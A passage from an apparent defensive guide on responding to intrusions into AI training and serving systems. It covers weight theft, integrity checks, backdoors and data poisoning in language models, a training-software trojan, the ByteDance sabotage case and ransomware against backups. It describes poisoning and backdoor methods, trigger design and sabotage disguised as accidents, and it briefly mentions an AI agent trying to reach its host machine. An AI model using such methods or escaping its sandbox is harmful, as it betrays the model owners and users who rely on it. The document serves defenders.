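2. The copy works without any service that the owner controls.
3. The owner therefore has no means of switching it off.
4. So nobody can contain the theft of weights.

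The first three steps are correct, except for rare models tied to particular hardware. The fourth doesn't follow from them, because responders can interrupt a theft and the thief may be unable to decrypt the copy. It also equates containment with getting the copy back, but containment means stopping further harm. How much harm the owner can still stop depends on the model.

If an intruder copies an unmodified open-weight model such as Llama from a company's server, the company doesn't need to contain that copy, because anyone can already download the model. The team should spend its time on any documents, user conversations and credentials that were on the server. Losing those would be much worse, and a report that "our model was stolen" can distract people from that loss.

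A model fine-tuned from a public one can often be copied out before anyone can respond, because many companies fine-tune by adding a small adapter file to the public model. A 200 MB adapter takes 1.6 seconds to copy at 1 Gbit/s, and under three minutes even at 10 Mbit/s. No team can detect and isolate an intruder that quickly, so companies have to restrict who can read the file beforehand. Losing an adapter usually costs less than losing a frontier model, but it can expose more personal information. An insurer's adapter, for example, may have memorised parts of customers' claims, and replacing it would not undo the exposure.

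Responders have the best chance of stopping a theft in progress when the target is a frontier model, but they are in the worst position once it has been copied. In Brown and colleagues' example, a model with 1.8 trillion weights takes eight hours to copy at 1 Gbit/s, or half an hour if the thief compresses it 16-fold. A tight cap on outbound data can stretch that to days, giving an owner with good monitoring a realistic chance of stopping the copy. Running the full-size model takes at least 45 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, which rules out many criminals but not a state or a well-funded company.

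A complete stolen copy of a model loses commercial value as newer models appear, but it doesn't become less able to cause harm, such as by helping someone build a weapon. The owner's filters no longer apply, and the thief can train away any remaining refusals. For models that could do serious harm, it makes sense to accept frequent false alarms and let an automatic rule cut the connection before anyone knows whether a theft is under way.

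## Whether weights and training data have been altered

An intruder who can read a model's files can often change them too. Unlike a stolen copy, which causes harm elsewhere, an altered model stays with its owner, who may put it into service. A file or dataset has integrity if its contents are exactly what the people entitled to change it last approved. A model can therefore have integrity even if it was badly trained or a thief has copied it.

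Intruders can hide code in a model file, change the weights, or poison the training data by adding or editing examples so that a model learns something its owner didn't intend. A check that finds one kind of tampering can miss the others.

| Tampering | Effect | Check that can find it | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code hidden in a model file | Runs commands on the machine that loads or uses the model | Scanning the file, or running it on an isolated machine | Code that waits for a certain input or date |
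| Changed weights | The model answers differently, perhaps only when a trigger is present | Comparing the file's digest with an earlier record | Weights first saved during the intrusion |
| Poisoned training data | Harms every model trained on the data afterwards | Comparing the data with an earlier copy | Data that somebody poisoned before the owner collected it |

### Digests and signatures

SHA-256 is the most common way to compute a file's digest, or fingerprint. It turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and nobody has published a practical way to make a different file with the same digest. If a model file's digest today matches the one its owner recorded in March, the file is the same as it was in March.

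The check takes little time. At 1 GB a second, one machine computes the digest of a 140 GB model in under two and a half minutes. Fifty full checkpoints of 980 GB each would take one machine almost 14 hours, or 16 machines about 50 minutes.

Where the owner stores the models' digests matters more than how they are computed, because an intruder who replaces a model can also replace its digest if both are on the same storage. Digitally signing the list of digests makes this harder. Anyone can check the signature with the owner's public key, but only someone with the matching private key can sign a new list.

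The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a specification and a free tool that apply this to models:

1. The signer's program computes a digest for every file in the model's folder, including its settings and tokenizer as well as the weights.
2. It writes the file names and digests into a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
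4. Before loading the model, the user's program computes the digests again, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. A changed or missing file makes the check fail.

The signer can use an ordinary private key or Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, the signer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that lasts only minutes. Sigstore then enters the signature in a public log that accepts additions but no deletions. Even an intruder who controls all of a company's storage can't remove that entry, and its date shows whether the signature predates the break-in.

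### What a matching digest leaves open

Comparing digests shows only whether a file matches an earlier version. Hugging Face could verify its published packages after the July intrusion because it had a record of the expected digests. A team without such a record can't use digests to tell whether its files have been altered.

Suppose an intruder enters a training cluster on 10 March and the owner discovers this on 14 March. The owner can easily check a model approved on 1 March against its digest, which is stored in a separate account. A checkpoint from 12 March also has a digest, which the cluster computed seconds after saving the file. If that digest still matches, nobody has changed the checkpoint since the 12th. But the intruder may have altered the weights in memory before the cluster saved them, in which case the digest would match the altered weights.

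A valid signature does not guarantee that a model is safe to load. An intruder who controls the system that signs new models can give a harmful model a valid signature. An intruder can also restore an old version that the owner withdrew because of a flaw, and its signature will still be valid. Serving machines therefore have to check a model's version as well as who signed it.

A digest mismatch can occur without an attack, because converting a model to another format or storing its weights in fewer bits changes the digest. If the conversion always gives the same output, engineers can repeat it from a verified original and compare the results. They usually can't check training this way, because GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the small rounding differences grow until two untampered runs produce different files.

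### Looking for code in model files

Most scanners for malicious model files read the file without running it and look for the names of dangerous functions. Attackers can evade them by using a less familiar function that does the same thing, or by compressing the file in a way the scanner can't open. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, a tool that runs the model and observes what happens.

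ModelShield loads each model in an isolated process and runs it on made-up input of a suitable type. It records system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, start a program or connect to a network. It filters out calls that come from the ordinary activity of the surrounding software, then compares the rest with 195 attack patterns. One pattern is reading a private key and then sending a similar amount of data to an outside address.

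Ali and Case ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the models they scanned there. They describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware, so many of the others may be security researchers' tests. One of the two was presented as a language model with about 300 MB of weights, but its weight file was 10 KB and contained a command that gave the attacker control of the machine. It had 108 downloads in the three days before ModelShield flagged it. By 19 August, the tool had scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones.

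Four scanners that read files without running them were tested on the 41 malicious models ModelShield had found. ModelAudit did best, detecting 93%, while ModelScan detected 29%. The comparison favors ModelShield because it leaves out any malicious models that ModelShield missed. Ali and Case also ran the four scanners on 10,000 of the models in the study and checked every alert by hand. They found eight malicious models, five of which ModelShield had caught. If ModelShield missed the same share across the whole study, the total would be about 66 rather than 41, but eight models are too few for a reliable estimate.

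On a published test set of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files, ModelShield found 47 of the malicious files and raised no false alarms. Most of the 37 it missed did only harmless things when run, such as printing a message. Five others needed software that the test machine lacked, and four attacked only Windows. ModelAudit found 82 of the 84 malicious files but also flagged 91 of the harmless ones.

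A company with 200 models in its registry could run ModelShield on all of them in about an hour. A scanner with ModelAudit's false-alarm rate would leave someone about 70 harmless files to examine by hand. Using both is still sensible, since hidden code may wait for a date or an input that ModelShield never supplies. The test should also use each model after loading it, because the code in 19 of the 41 malicious models ran only then. ModelShield's evaluation excluded files larger than 5 GB, so the team may have to examine a large model in pieces.

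Storing weights in SafeTensors, a format that holds only numbers and their descriptions, removes this danger almost entirely. Converting a suspect pickle file requires loading it first, so engineers should do that on an isolated machine. The conversion removes hidden code but keeps any changes made to the weights.

### Why testing can't clear a model

A backdoor in a model is behaviour planted in the weights that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger may be a rare phrase, a writing style or, as Matsuoka points out, the name of a tool that an AI agent has available. Testing how the model behaves can't rule one out:

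1. Without the trigger, a model with a backdoor gives the same answers as a clean one.
2. The attacker chose the trigger, and the testers don't know it.
3. The testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.
4. A model can therefore pass every test and still have a backdoor.

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, and testing them all at a million a second would take 32 years.

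The third step needs more support, because a clever tester wouldn't search blindly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) supports it with two mathematical results about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. The paper's example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few of the least significant digits of the loan amount.

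"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that, if secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can alter a classifier without being detected by testers who can only send inputs and read the answers. The attacker can take any classifier *h* and build an altered version *h*′ that first checks whether certain low-order digits of the input form a valid signature of the rest. If they do, *h*′ gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it gives the same answer as *h*. Finding an input on which the two differ would require forging a signature, so no tester with a realistic amount of computing power could find one, even with both models to compare.

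Their other result is stronger but applies to fewer models. It holds even when the tester has the training data and the full description of the model, including its weights. For a method called random Fourier features, the attacker can follow the training procedure exactly and tamper only with its random numbers. No efficient test can then tell the tampered model from a clean one, assuming that a problem called continuous learning with errors is as hard as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser and colleagues proved something similar for networks with a single hidden layer, under a different assumption.

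The two results rule out a general guarantee that passing enough tests makes a model safe. They don't show that an undetectable backdoor is possible in a large language model whose weights the tester can inspect. In the signature construction, somebody who inspected the network might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that signature-based backdoors can survive further training, so it isn't a dependable cure. Adding random noise to each input can disable an undetected backdoor, but only if the owner knows roughly how much the attacker alters the inputs.

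Testing is still worth doing because a model that fails is certainly unfit for use, but a pass is only weak evidence that the model is clean. If the chance of a backdoor was 5% before testing and the tests would detect one backdoor in ten, a clean result lowers it to 4.5%. As with theft, the initial estimate depends on who the intruder was, and a cryptocurrency miner has little reason to plant a backdoor.

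### How little poisoned data is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. In the largest experiment of its kind at the time, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data.

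Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training data.

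Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data when they poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In a separate test with a backdoor that made the model switch languages, further training on clean data weakened the backdoor only slowly.

The 250 documents that made a 13-billion-weight model produce gibberish contain about 420,000 tokens, or roughly 2 MB of text, which takes seconds to upload. For a responder, the result mostly shows how little an intruder needs to change. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and 13 billion weights is small by current standards, so 250 documents may not be enough to plant a subtle backdoor in a frontier model.

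Reading a random sample is unlikely to find the poisoned documents. The largest model's training set had 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents if they average 1,000 tokens each. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one poisoned document. Comparing each file's digest with one recorded before the intrusion would identify every changed file, and the reviewer could then read only the differences.

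### Working out the trigger

Defenders have a better chance if they already have examples of the trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who only poisons data can't hide the trigger's rule the way one can hide a cryptographic key. The attacker has to give the model enough labelled examples to learn the rule, and a defender with equally many examples can learn it by training a model the same way. If the rule is too complex to learn from examples, the attacker's model can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

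Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. The attacker and the defender each had 10,000 examples of the trigger. The table shows how accurately each side's model distinguished new triggers from ordinary inputs, where guessing would score 50%.

| Rule for the trigger | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position in a list of numbers | 86–94% | 85–93% |
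| A secret combination of all the positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| A sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| A writing style | 79% | 80% |
| A statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

These success rates are for reconstructing a trigger's rule, not for detecting whether a model has a backdoor. A responder rarely has 10,000 examples. For the rule about one secret position, the defender scored 67% to 79% with 1,000 examples, and with 100 examples did barely better than guessing.

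In another experiment, Kaneko's defender started without examples and used an older search method to propose likely triggers from the model's weights. This worked for triggers made of up to eight required phrases and mostly failed at ten. But the experimenter already knew which response the backdoor produced and searched for inputs that produced it, so a responder who doesn't know what the backdoor makes the model do can't run the same search.

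Kaneko's proof excludes attackers who edit the weights or tamper with the random numbers used in training, so it doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues. The proof is reassuring if the intruder reached only the data store, but an intruder who controlled the training machines could have done either.

### A trojan in the training software

Attackers can also hide malicious code in the software that runs the training. Training and serving software accepts extensions from other companies, mostly to support different kinds of chips, and these extensions can read and change the numbers inside a model while it trains. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, a widely used program of this kind, to test what such an extension could do. A victim might install a trojan like this as a free package that promises faster training.

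In each training step, the software calculates a gradient, which specifies how to adjust every weight, and then the optimizer makes the adjustment. The AiSpy trojan acts between these two operations. An accomplice first adds to the training data a single poisoned image containing a faint pattern that looks like noise. The trojan detects the pattern, removes it, feeds the image back into the next 200 batches and multiplies the image's gradient by five. The image therefore affects the model about as much as a thousand images would.

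With one poisoned image and no trojan, a standard backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, a common set of small pictures, worked 0.3% of the time. With the trojan it worked 97.2% of the time. (Rahaman and colleagues claim over 97% on all three of their datasets, but their own results for the other two range from 92% to 96%.)

Most defences failed against the trojan. Two filters for poisoned data found at least 90% of the poisoned CIFAR images when these made up 2.5% or more of the set, but missed the poisoned image when there was only one. Five malware scanners didn't flag the trojan. Neural Cleanse, which looks for backdoors in finished models, detected none of the backdoored models. STRIP, another detection method, recognised only 12% to 16% of inputs with the trigger and flagged more than half of the clean ones. For the tests on finished models, Rahaman and colleagues chose a backdoor that its inventors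 had designed to evade these detectors. The trojan preserved the backdoor's ability to evade detection, but it wouldn't have given a cruder backdoor that ability.

AiSpy can also leak a company's training settings, such as the learning rate, through the model itself. It spreads each bit of the settings over 1,024 weights, changing each weight slightly. Anyone with the key can read the settings from the published model, and the hidden bits survive pruning and further training. Rahaman and colleagues recovered all 14 bits in each of 57 runs. A cap on outgoing traffic wouldn't stop this leak, because the owner publishes the model deliberately.

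This was a laboratory demonstration, with backdoors only in image classifiers, and the backdoor needs an accomplice outside the system. But if an intruder could install software on the training machines, the data and the training code may both match their digests while the resulting model has a backdoor. Package signing doesn't rule this out, because it shows who published an extension but not what it does when it runs. Before training resumes, the team has to compare every installed package and registered extension with a list from outside the cluster and remove anything it can't account for.

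### The ByteDance intern

An insider carried out the best-known sabotage of training jobs. In October 2024 ByteDance confirmed that an intern had interfered with model training in its commercialisation technology team, according to Lv, in *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*. The company had dismissed the intern, Tian Keyu, in August. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company later sued for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and dated the tampering to June and July.

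The court awarded 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the larger claim. ByteDance has appealed, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Tian said on a podcast in October 2026 that the interference amounted to stopping or freezing a colleague's jobs about five times in ten days. Former colleagues replied with a technical report that alleges hidden sabotage from March to 30 July 2024. Z Finance (2026), in *双面田柯宇*, summarises the report and notes that it gives only one side and that Tian had not publicly responded to it.

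If the colleagues' account is right, the sabotage was designed to look like accidental failures. In an early project, a script added random noise to stored text features, the lists of numbers that represent captions for an image model. The script then rescaled the features to their original overall size, so the monitoring tools showed nothing unusual while the model failed to learn. In a later project, altered code occasionally reversed the optimizer's adjustments. Another change made one process skip a step in which all the GPUs exchange results, which left hundreds of them waiting.

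The alleged probability of a skipped step was between one in 2¹⁸ and one in 2²¹. If each of 512 GPUs ran that code once per training step, a skip would occur about once in 512 steps at the higher rate and once in 4,096 at the lower. Engineers would suspect a faulty cable or chip. The colleagues say they worked in shifts around the clock for more than two months looking for the cause.

Tian's colleagues looked inside a container on a machine that kept failing and found that somebody had changed a file in PyTorch, the library that ran the training. The change made each machine choose its training examples using its own clock, so some examples came up many times and others never did. According to the login records, only the failing machine's owners and Tian had used it. The colleagues also say they found a script that restored a file's old modification time after changing it.

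A search for recently modified files would have missed that change, but comparing the installed library's digests with those of the official release would have found it in minutes. The noisy text features need a different check, because a digest computed after the script ran would have matched them. Recomputing a few features from the original captions would have exposed the difference.

The dispute over dates also matters because a team that accepted June as the start would have trusted everything saved in March, April and May. After any intrusion, responders should work from the earliest start date the evidence allows, even if a later one seems more likely.

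### What to check besides the weights

Matsuoka argues that scanning a checkpoint can't clear a system, because an attacker can plant the same hidden behaviour in the files and services around an unchanged model. The main ones are:

- Adapters, merged models and compressed copies. Each has its own digest, so checking the base model doesn't cover them. Engineers can regenerate a merged or compressed copy from verified parts.
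- The tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers that the model reads. Swapping two entries can make a model misread a word such as "not" without any change to its weights.
- Templates and system prompts, which wrap each user's message in standing instructions. An intruder can add an instruction that applies only when a certain word appears. These are short text files, so a person can read all of them.
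- Vector indexes and an agent's stored memory. A planted passage can reach users as soon as a search finds it. Rebuilding the index from verified documents is usually easier than inspecting it.
- The runtime, meaning the libraries, extensions, plugins and loading scripts that run the model.

Signing the whole model folder covers the tokenizer and any templates stored there. Indexes, memory and the runtime are usually elsewhere, so they need their own records.

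### Deciding what to trust

In the table below, "first access" is the earliest date the intruder could have entered, and an "outside" digest is one the intruder couldn't have edited.

| What responders find | What they can conclude | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The file matches an outside digest from before first access | Nobody has changed it since then | Use it, once the tokenizer, templates and runtime also pass |
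| The file doesn't match its outside digest | Somebody or some process changed it | Keep it as evidence, check whether a conversion explains the change, and use the approved version instead |
| The file has no earlier digest | Nothing either way | Look for an older copy elsewhere and scan for hidden code; don't let good test results clear it |
| A checkpoint was first saved after first access | Its digest can reveal only later changes | Treat it as suspect unless the data, the runtime and the training machines all pass |
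| Data changed after first access | Models trained on it since may be poisoned | Compare it with an earlier copy, account for every difference, and withdraw those models until that is done |
| Somebody altered the training software | Every checkpoint saved since may be faulty, even if the data is intact | Rebuild the software from verified packages and treat those checkpoints as suspect |

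## Restoring from a clean point, or retraining

Once responders know which files they can trust, they need to replace the others with good copies or recreate them. NIST's draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) describes recovery work that ranges in difficulty from restoring data from a backup or updating some software, to returning the whole system to an older version, to retraining the model completely. How much of this work an organisation faces depends mostly on which copies exist from before the attack.

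### Checkpoints, replicas, snapshots and backups

Checkpoints are usually on the storage that the training run writes to, and snapshots are usually on the same system as the volume they record. A replica is on a second system but copies every change to the original. A backup is also on another system, but later changes to the original don't affect it.

How many of these a locker can destroy depends on where its operator has administrator rights.

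| Copy | Administrator of one training machine | Administrator of the storage or cloud account |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint on the shared volume | Can encrypt it | Can delete it |
| Replica | Damages it when replication copies the change | Can delete it |
| Snapshot | Usually can't reach it | Can delete it |
| Backup in the same account | Needs credentials found on the machine | Can delete it |
| Locked backup in a separate account | Can't change it | Can't change it |
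| Offline copy | Can't reach it | Can't reach it until somebody connects it |

Snapshots take up space only for blocks that have changed since they were taken, so ransomware that rewrites every byte of a 50 TB volume makes them grow by 50 TB. Some storage systems delete old snapshots automatically when space runs out.

Microsoft's *Storm-0501’s evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes an attacker with the rights in the last column. At a large company, the criminal group Storm-0501 found an account with the highest administrator rights and no second login factor. The group reset the account's password and made itself owner of the company's subscriptions on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. After copying the data out, it deleted snapshots, virtual machine restore points, storage accounts and backup containers.

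Some deletions failed because the company had set locks and immutability policies, which forbid changes to stored data. Storm-0501 then removed many of those protections and continued deleting. Where an immutability policy remained, the group encrypted the data with a new key and deleted the key. This shouldn't have made the data unrecoverable, because Azure keeps deleted keys recoverable for 90 days by default. The group did all this without a ransomware program, so malware scanners on the company's machines would have had little to detect.

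### Locks, and who must not be able to open them

An object lock keeps a file in cloud storage from being deleted or overwritten until a chosen date. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes. In compliance mode, not even the root user, who controls the account, can delete a locked file or shorten the lock. The only way to remove the file early is to delete the whole account. In governance mode, anyone with a particular permission can override the lock, and Amazon's web console does so by default when they delete a file.

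Scality's *Ransomware-Proof Backup*, a storage vendor's guide, claims that even the most privileged administrators can't delete locked files, but this is true only in compliance mode. In governance mode, a stolen administrator login may be enough to delete them.

An object lock protects one version of a file. An attacker can still save an encrypted version under the same name, or add a marker that makes the file look deleted. Responders who don't know this may think they have lost a backup that is still there. To recover it, they have to request the older version explicitly. The lock also doesn't stop an attacker from reading the file.

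Training jobs, cluster administrators and everyday storage administrators should not be able to delete backups, because attackers are most likely to steal their credentials. A training job only needs permission to add files to the backup store. The owner also has to restrict several less obvious rights: overriding governance mode, removing a legal hold (a lock with no end date), closing the account, and destroying the key that decrypts the backups. Each of these should require two people, using logins that don't depend on the company's normal identity system, since Storm-0501 took over that kind of system.

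Attackers also look for the backup system's credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* (2026) reports that stealing them was the first recorded step in an attack on a group of British schools.

CISA's *#StopRansomware Guide* recommends keeping offline, encrypted backups and testing them regularly. It is more cautious about immutable storage, which can conflict with some regulations and become expensive if misconfigured. For example, a company that locks customer records for a year can't delete one person's data from the locked copy, even if the law requires it. Matsuoka wants at least one recovery copy offline or under separate administration. Keeping finished models offline is easy, since four 140 GB models fit on one portable drive.

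### What large copies cost

The fifty checkpoints in the earlier example take up 49 TB. Copying them all takes about 11 hours at 10 Gbit/s, or four and a half days at 1 Gbit/s. Copying a single 980 GB checkpoint takes 13 minutes at 10 Gbit/s, so a daily copy is practical.

Scality recommends locking checkpoints for 30 to 90 days from the moment the cluster creates them. Assuming ordinary cloud storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, keeping one checkpoint a day under a 90-day lock takes 88 TB and costs about $1,760 a month. Locking hourly checkpoints for the same period would take more than 2,100 TB and cost about $42,000 a month. If the files are locked in compliance mode, the owner can't delete them early to reduce the bill. DoiT, a cloud consultancy, points out that even AWS support can't remove them.

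Reading the data back can cost more than storing it, because the GPUs may be idle during the transfer. A petabyte of training data takes more than nine days to transfer at 10 Gbit/s, and leaving 512 GPUs idle for that long costs about $341,000. Scality suggests moving copies of this size physically. Fifty 20 TB drives, read in parallel at 250 MB a second each, deliver a petabyte in 22 hours after they arrive on site.

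Scality also proposes checking the digests of 0.1% to 1% of backup files each month, and expects this to detect tampering with extremely high confidence. The claim holds when the tampering is widespread. A random sample of 100 files from a set of 10,000 will include an altered file more than 99% of the time if an attacker has altered 5% of the set, but only 1% of the time if the attacker has altered a single file. Sampling is fine as a routine check, but before a restore the team should check the digest of every file it will use.

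### Why first access sets the restore point

The clean restore point is the latest saved state that responders can show either predates the intrusion or was unaffected by it. The latest backup from before the encryption may not qualify, because the intruder may already have been inside when the backup ran.

In the British school case, attackers linked to the ransomware group 3AM were active from 10 to 19 September 2026 and encrypted 37 machines. They created two administrator accounts on 14 September, so a backup of the login system from the 18th would have restored both accounts. Investigators never established how the attackers got in, according to Infosecurity Magazine, so even a backup from 9 September might not have been clean.

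Suppose the 512-GPU training run from the earlier examples, which costs $1,536 an hour, copies a checkpoint to locked storage at 10:00 every second day. Ransomware encrypts the shared volume at 22:00 on 20 June, when the latest copy is 36 hours old. If that copy is clean, the owner loses 36 × $1,536 = $55,296 of training.

Investigators then find that the intruder entered at 22:00 on 10 June. The dwell time, from first access to discovery, is ten days, and the run did 240 hours of training in that time, worth $368,640. The last copy from before the intrusion dates from 10:00 on 9 June, which adds 36 hours to the loss. The owner has to repeat 276 hours of training, worth $423,936.

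The table adds the other costs, assuming that rebuilding leaves the cluster idle for three days and that six engineers at $100 an hour work for one week in the short case and two in the long one. The data repair figure covers checking and reprocessing whatever changed during the ten days.

| Cost | Last copy is clean | Ten-day dwell time |
|---|---|---|
| Training during the dwell time | $0 | $368,640 |
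| Training since the copy before that | $55,296 | $55,296 |
| Three days idle | $110,592 | $110,592 |
| Staff | $24,000 | $48,000 |
| Data repair | $0 | $20,000 |
| Total | $189,888 | $602,528 |

When the last copy is clean, the idle cluster costs twice as much as the lost training, so a faster rebuild saves the most. After a long dwell time, late detection causes most of the loss. Shortening either the rebuild or the time to detection by a day saves the owner the same $36,864.

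Evidence can also justify a later restore point. If complete logs show that the intruder didn't reach the training machines, their software or their data until the evening of 18 June, the copy from 17 June is clean. The owner then repeats 84 hours of training for $129,024 and saves $294,912. Two extra idle days of investigation would cost $73,728, so they are worthwhile if the chance of finding such evidence is better than one in four.

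Different systems can have different restore points. In this example, the team would restore the login system to a point before 10 June, but could keep using a model approved in March whose digest still matches.

Locks on backup copies have to last longer than an intruder can go unnoticed. Intruders were in some ShadowRay victims' systems for at least seven months, so a 30-day lock would have left those victims with no protected copy from before the break-in. Keeping one checkpoint a month for a year, along with every finished model, prevents this and costs little. When an incident begins, responders should also place a legal hold on the older copies so that their protection doesn't expire during the investigation.

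### Sysdig's estimate

Clark's range of $75,000 to $500,000 for rebuilding a fine-tuned model is based on current cloud GPU prices for several training runs, plus the time of the engineers who manage them. Clark gives no breakdown, model size or number of runs, so nobody outside Sysdig can check the estimate. If all the money went to GPUs at $3 an hour each, it would pay for 25,000 to 167,000 GPU-hours, or between two days and two weeks on 512 GPUs.

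The $423,936 in the example falls inside that range, but it covers part of a much larger run, while Clark's range covers a whole fine-tuned model.

Clark also writes that the hardware for one training run is relatively cheap and that costs build up through repeated experiments and labour. This suggests that good records could save a lot of money. If engineers needed ten runs to find settings that worked, an owner who still has the code, the data and those settings, which might fill only a few kilobytes, can repeat just the last run. If the settings are lost along with the model, the owner has to experiment again, and the upper end of Clark's range becomes more plausible.

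### What a usable restore contains

A weight file alone won't restore a service. *Can You Back Up an AI Model?* (2026), from the backup software vendor AvePoint, also lists data, configurations, permissions and dependent applications. Restoring a training run requires several more things.

| Part | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Weights | The owner has to retrain |
| Optimizer state | The model still works, but resumed training is unstable at first and may need a slow restart |
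| Data order, including random seeds | The run repeats some examples and skips others |
| Code and library versions | The checkpoint may not load, or may load and train differently |
| Configuration | Training may resume with the wrong learning rate or batch size |
| Tokenizer | The model reads the wrong words and may produce nonsense |
| Vector indexes | The endpoint answers without the company's documents, or with old ones |
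| Decryption keys | Nobody can read the backup |

After an intrusion, a record of data order can help the team identify clean checkpoints, even though a large run can usually tolerate some repeated examples without one. If the record shows that the run first read a poisoned file at step 41,000, that file did not affect the checkpoint from step 40,000. Without the record, the team has to distrust every checkpoint saved after the file changed. NIST also recommends recording the dataset version, the training settings and the date of training.

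An embedding model turns text into lists of numbers, and a search index works only with the model that produced its entries. If a team restores an old index alongside a newer embedding model, searches will return poor results without an error message. Rebuilding the index from verified documents avoids this, but the team has to restore the documents first.

Engineers can check most of the items in the table by loading an old backup, resuming training for a hundred steps, and comparing the model's error at each step with the original run's log. The values won't match exactly, but a missing optimizer state or a wrong setting usually causes a clear gap. At ten seconds a step, the test takes 17 minutes and costs about $430 on 512 GPUs. Scality suggests recovery tests every quarter, which seems about right.

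### The order of rebuilding

Recovering data is often quicker than getting the organisation running again. Bannier's *SA struggles to bounce back from ransomware* reports on a survey of South African organisations by the security company Sophos. Of those whose data attackers had encrypted, 99% eventually got it back, but only 40% fully recovered from the attack within a week.

Teams should reinstall machines from known images instead of cleaning them. Reinstalling also removes changes that responders missed, which is why Hugging Face rebuilt any machine it had doubts about. CISA recommends keeping "golden images", which are copies of a system with its software already installed, along with offline copies of the templates that describe cloud resources. It warns that some images won't install on different hardware, so teams need the separate installers too. An image made after the attacker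 first gained access may be compromised, like any other file from that period.

Each system in the following list relies on the ones before it. A compromised control plane will soon infect any clean training machine it manages.

1. Identity systems. In a survey by Semperis, which sells protection for such systems, 87% of ransomware victims said attackers had targeted theirs, according to CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. New passwords aren't enough. Storm-0501 made the victim's login system trust a domain that the group controlled, which let it sign in as almost any user. The team has to compare every administrator account and trusted domain with a list from before first access.
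2. The control plane. Engineers install it fresh from reviewed templates. Its old database may contain the intruder's service accounts and scheduled jobs, so restoring that database whole would bring them back.
3. Storage. The team reinstalls the management software, creates new administrator accounts and attaches the data read-only. It allows writes after checking the digests.
4. The model registry. Staff import the versions that match an outside digest and leave automatic deployment off.
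5. Training machines. Each gets a new image and verified packages, and the run then repeats the hundred-step test.
6. Inference endpoints. They load models from the rebuilt registry, with new credentials.

CISA instead ranks systems by how much health, safety and revenue depend on them. A team can follow both orders by first building a small clean environment with one identity server, one store and one endpoint. A hospital can then bring its triage model back online before it restores the training cluster.

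Machines also have to stay clean after the rebuild. CISA advises admitting only clean systems to the recovery network. Matsuoka warns that AI agents that share memory can copy the bad state back from one another, so synchronisation has to stay off until the team has rebuilt all of them. CISA's checklist puts password resets after the rebuild, which is too late for keys that an intruder is already using. It is safer to revoke those keys during containment, issue temporary ones, and replace the temporary keys at the end in case the intruder saw them.

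### Firmware, shared machines and rented machines

Malware in firmware, the software stored on the motherboard, network cards, drives and GPUs, can survive a rebuild because reinstalling the operating system doesn't replace it. Malware can also survive in the management controller, a small separate computer in most GPU servers that can restart or reinstall the machine while its main processors are off.

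An owner can reinstall firmware from the manufacturers' signed files, give the controllers new passwords, and move them to a separate network. If each machine takes an hour and eight are done at a time, the 64 machines behind 512 GPUs take eight hours, which costs $12,288 in idle time. That cost is reasonable if the intruder had administrator rights on the machines themselves, but harder to justify for a cryptocurrency miner that never left its container.

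Customers who rent whole machines usually can't reinstall the firmware. Their best option is to save the evidence, return the machines and ask for different ones. They should also tell the provider why, because the next customer may otherwise inherit the problem. A good contract specifies whether the provider erases the drives and reinstalls the firmware between customers.

Replacing one team's containers on a shared machine achieves little if the intruder has reached the host, as the agent behind ENCFORGE tried to do. Every team has to move off the host before an administrator reinstalls it. If the teams belong to different companies, only the provider can arrange this, and a customer who can't get a clear answer from it should restore elsewhere.

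### Encrypted, possibly altered, or without training data

If the attacker only encrypted files, restoring from a copy that predates first access is nearly always better than retraining. Retraining from scratch makes sense only if no copy exists and the model is worth more than the cost of a new training run.

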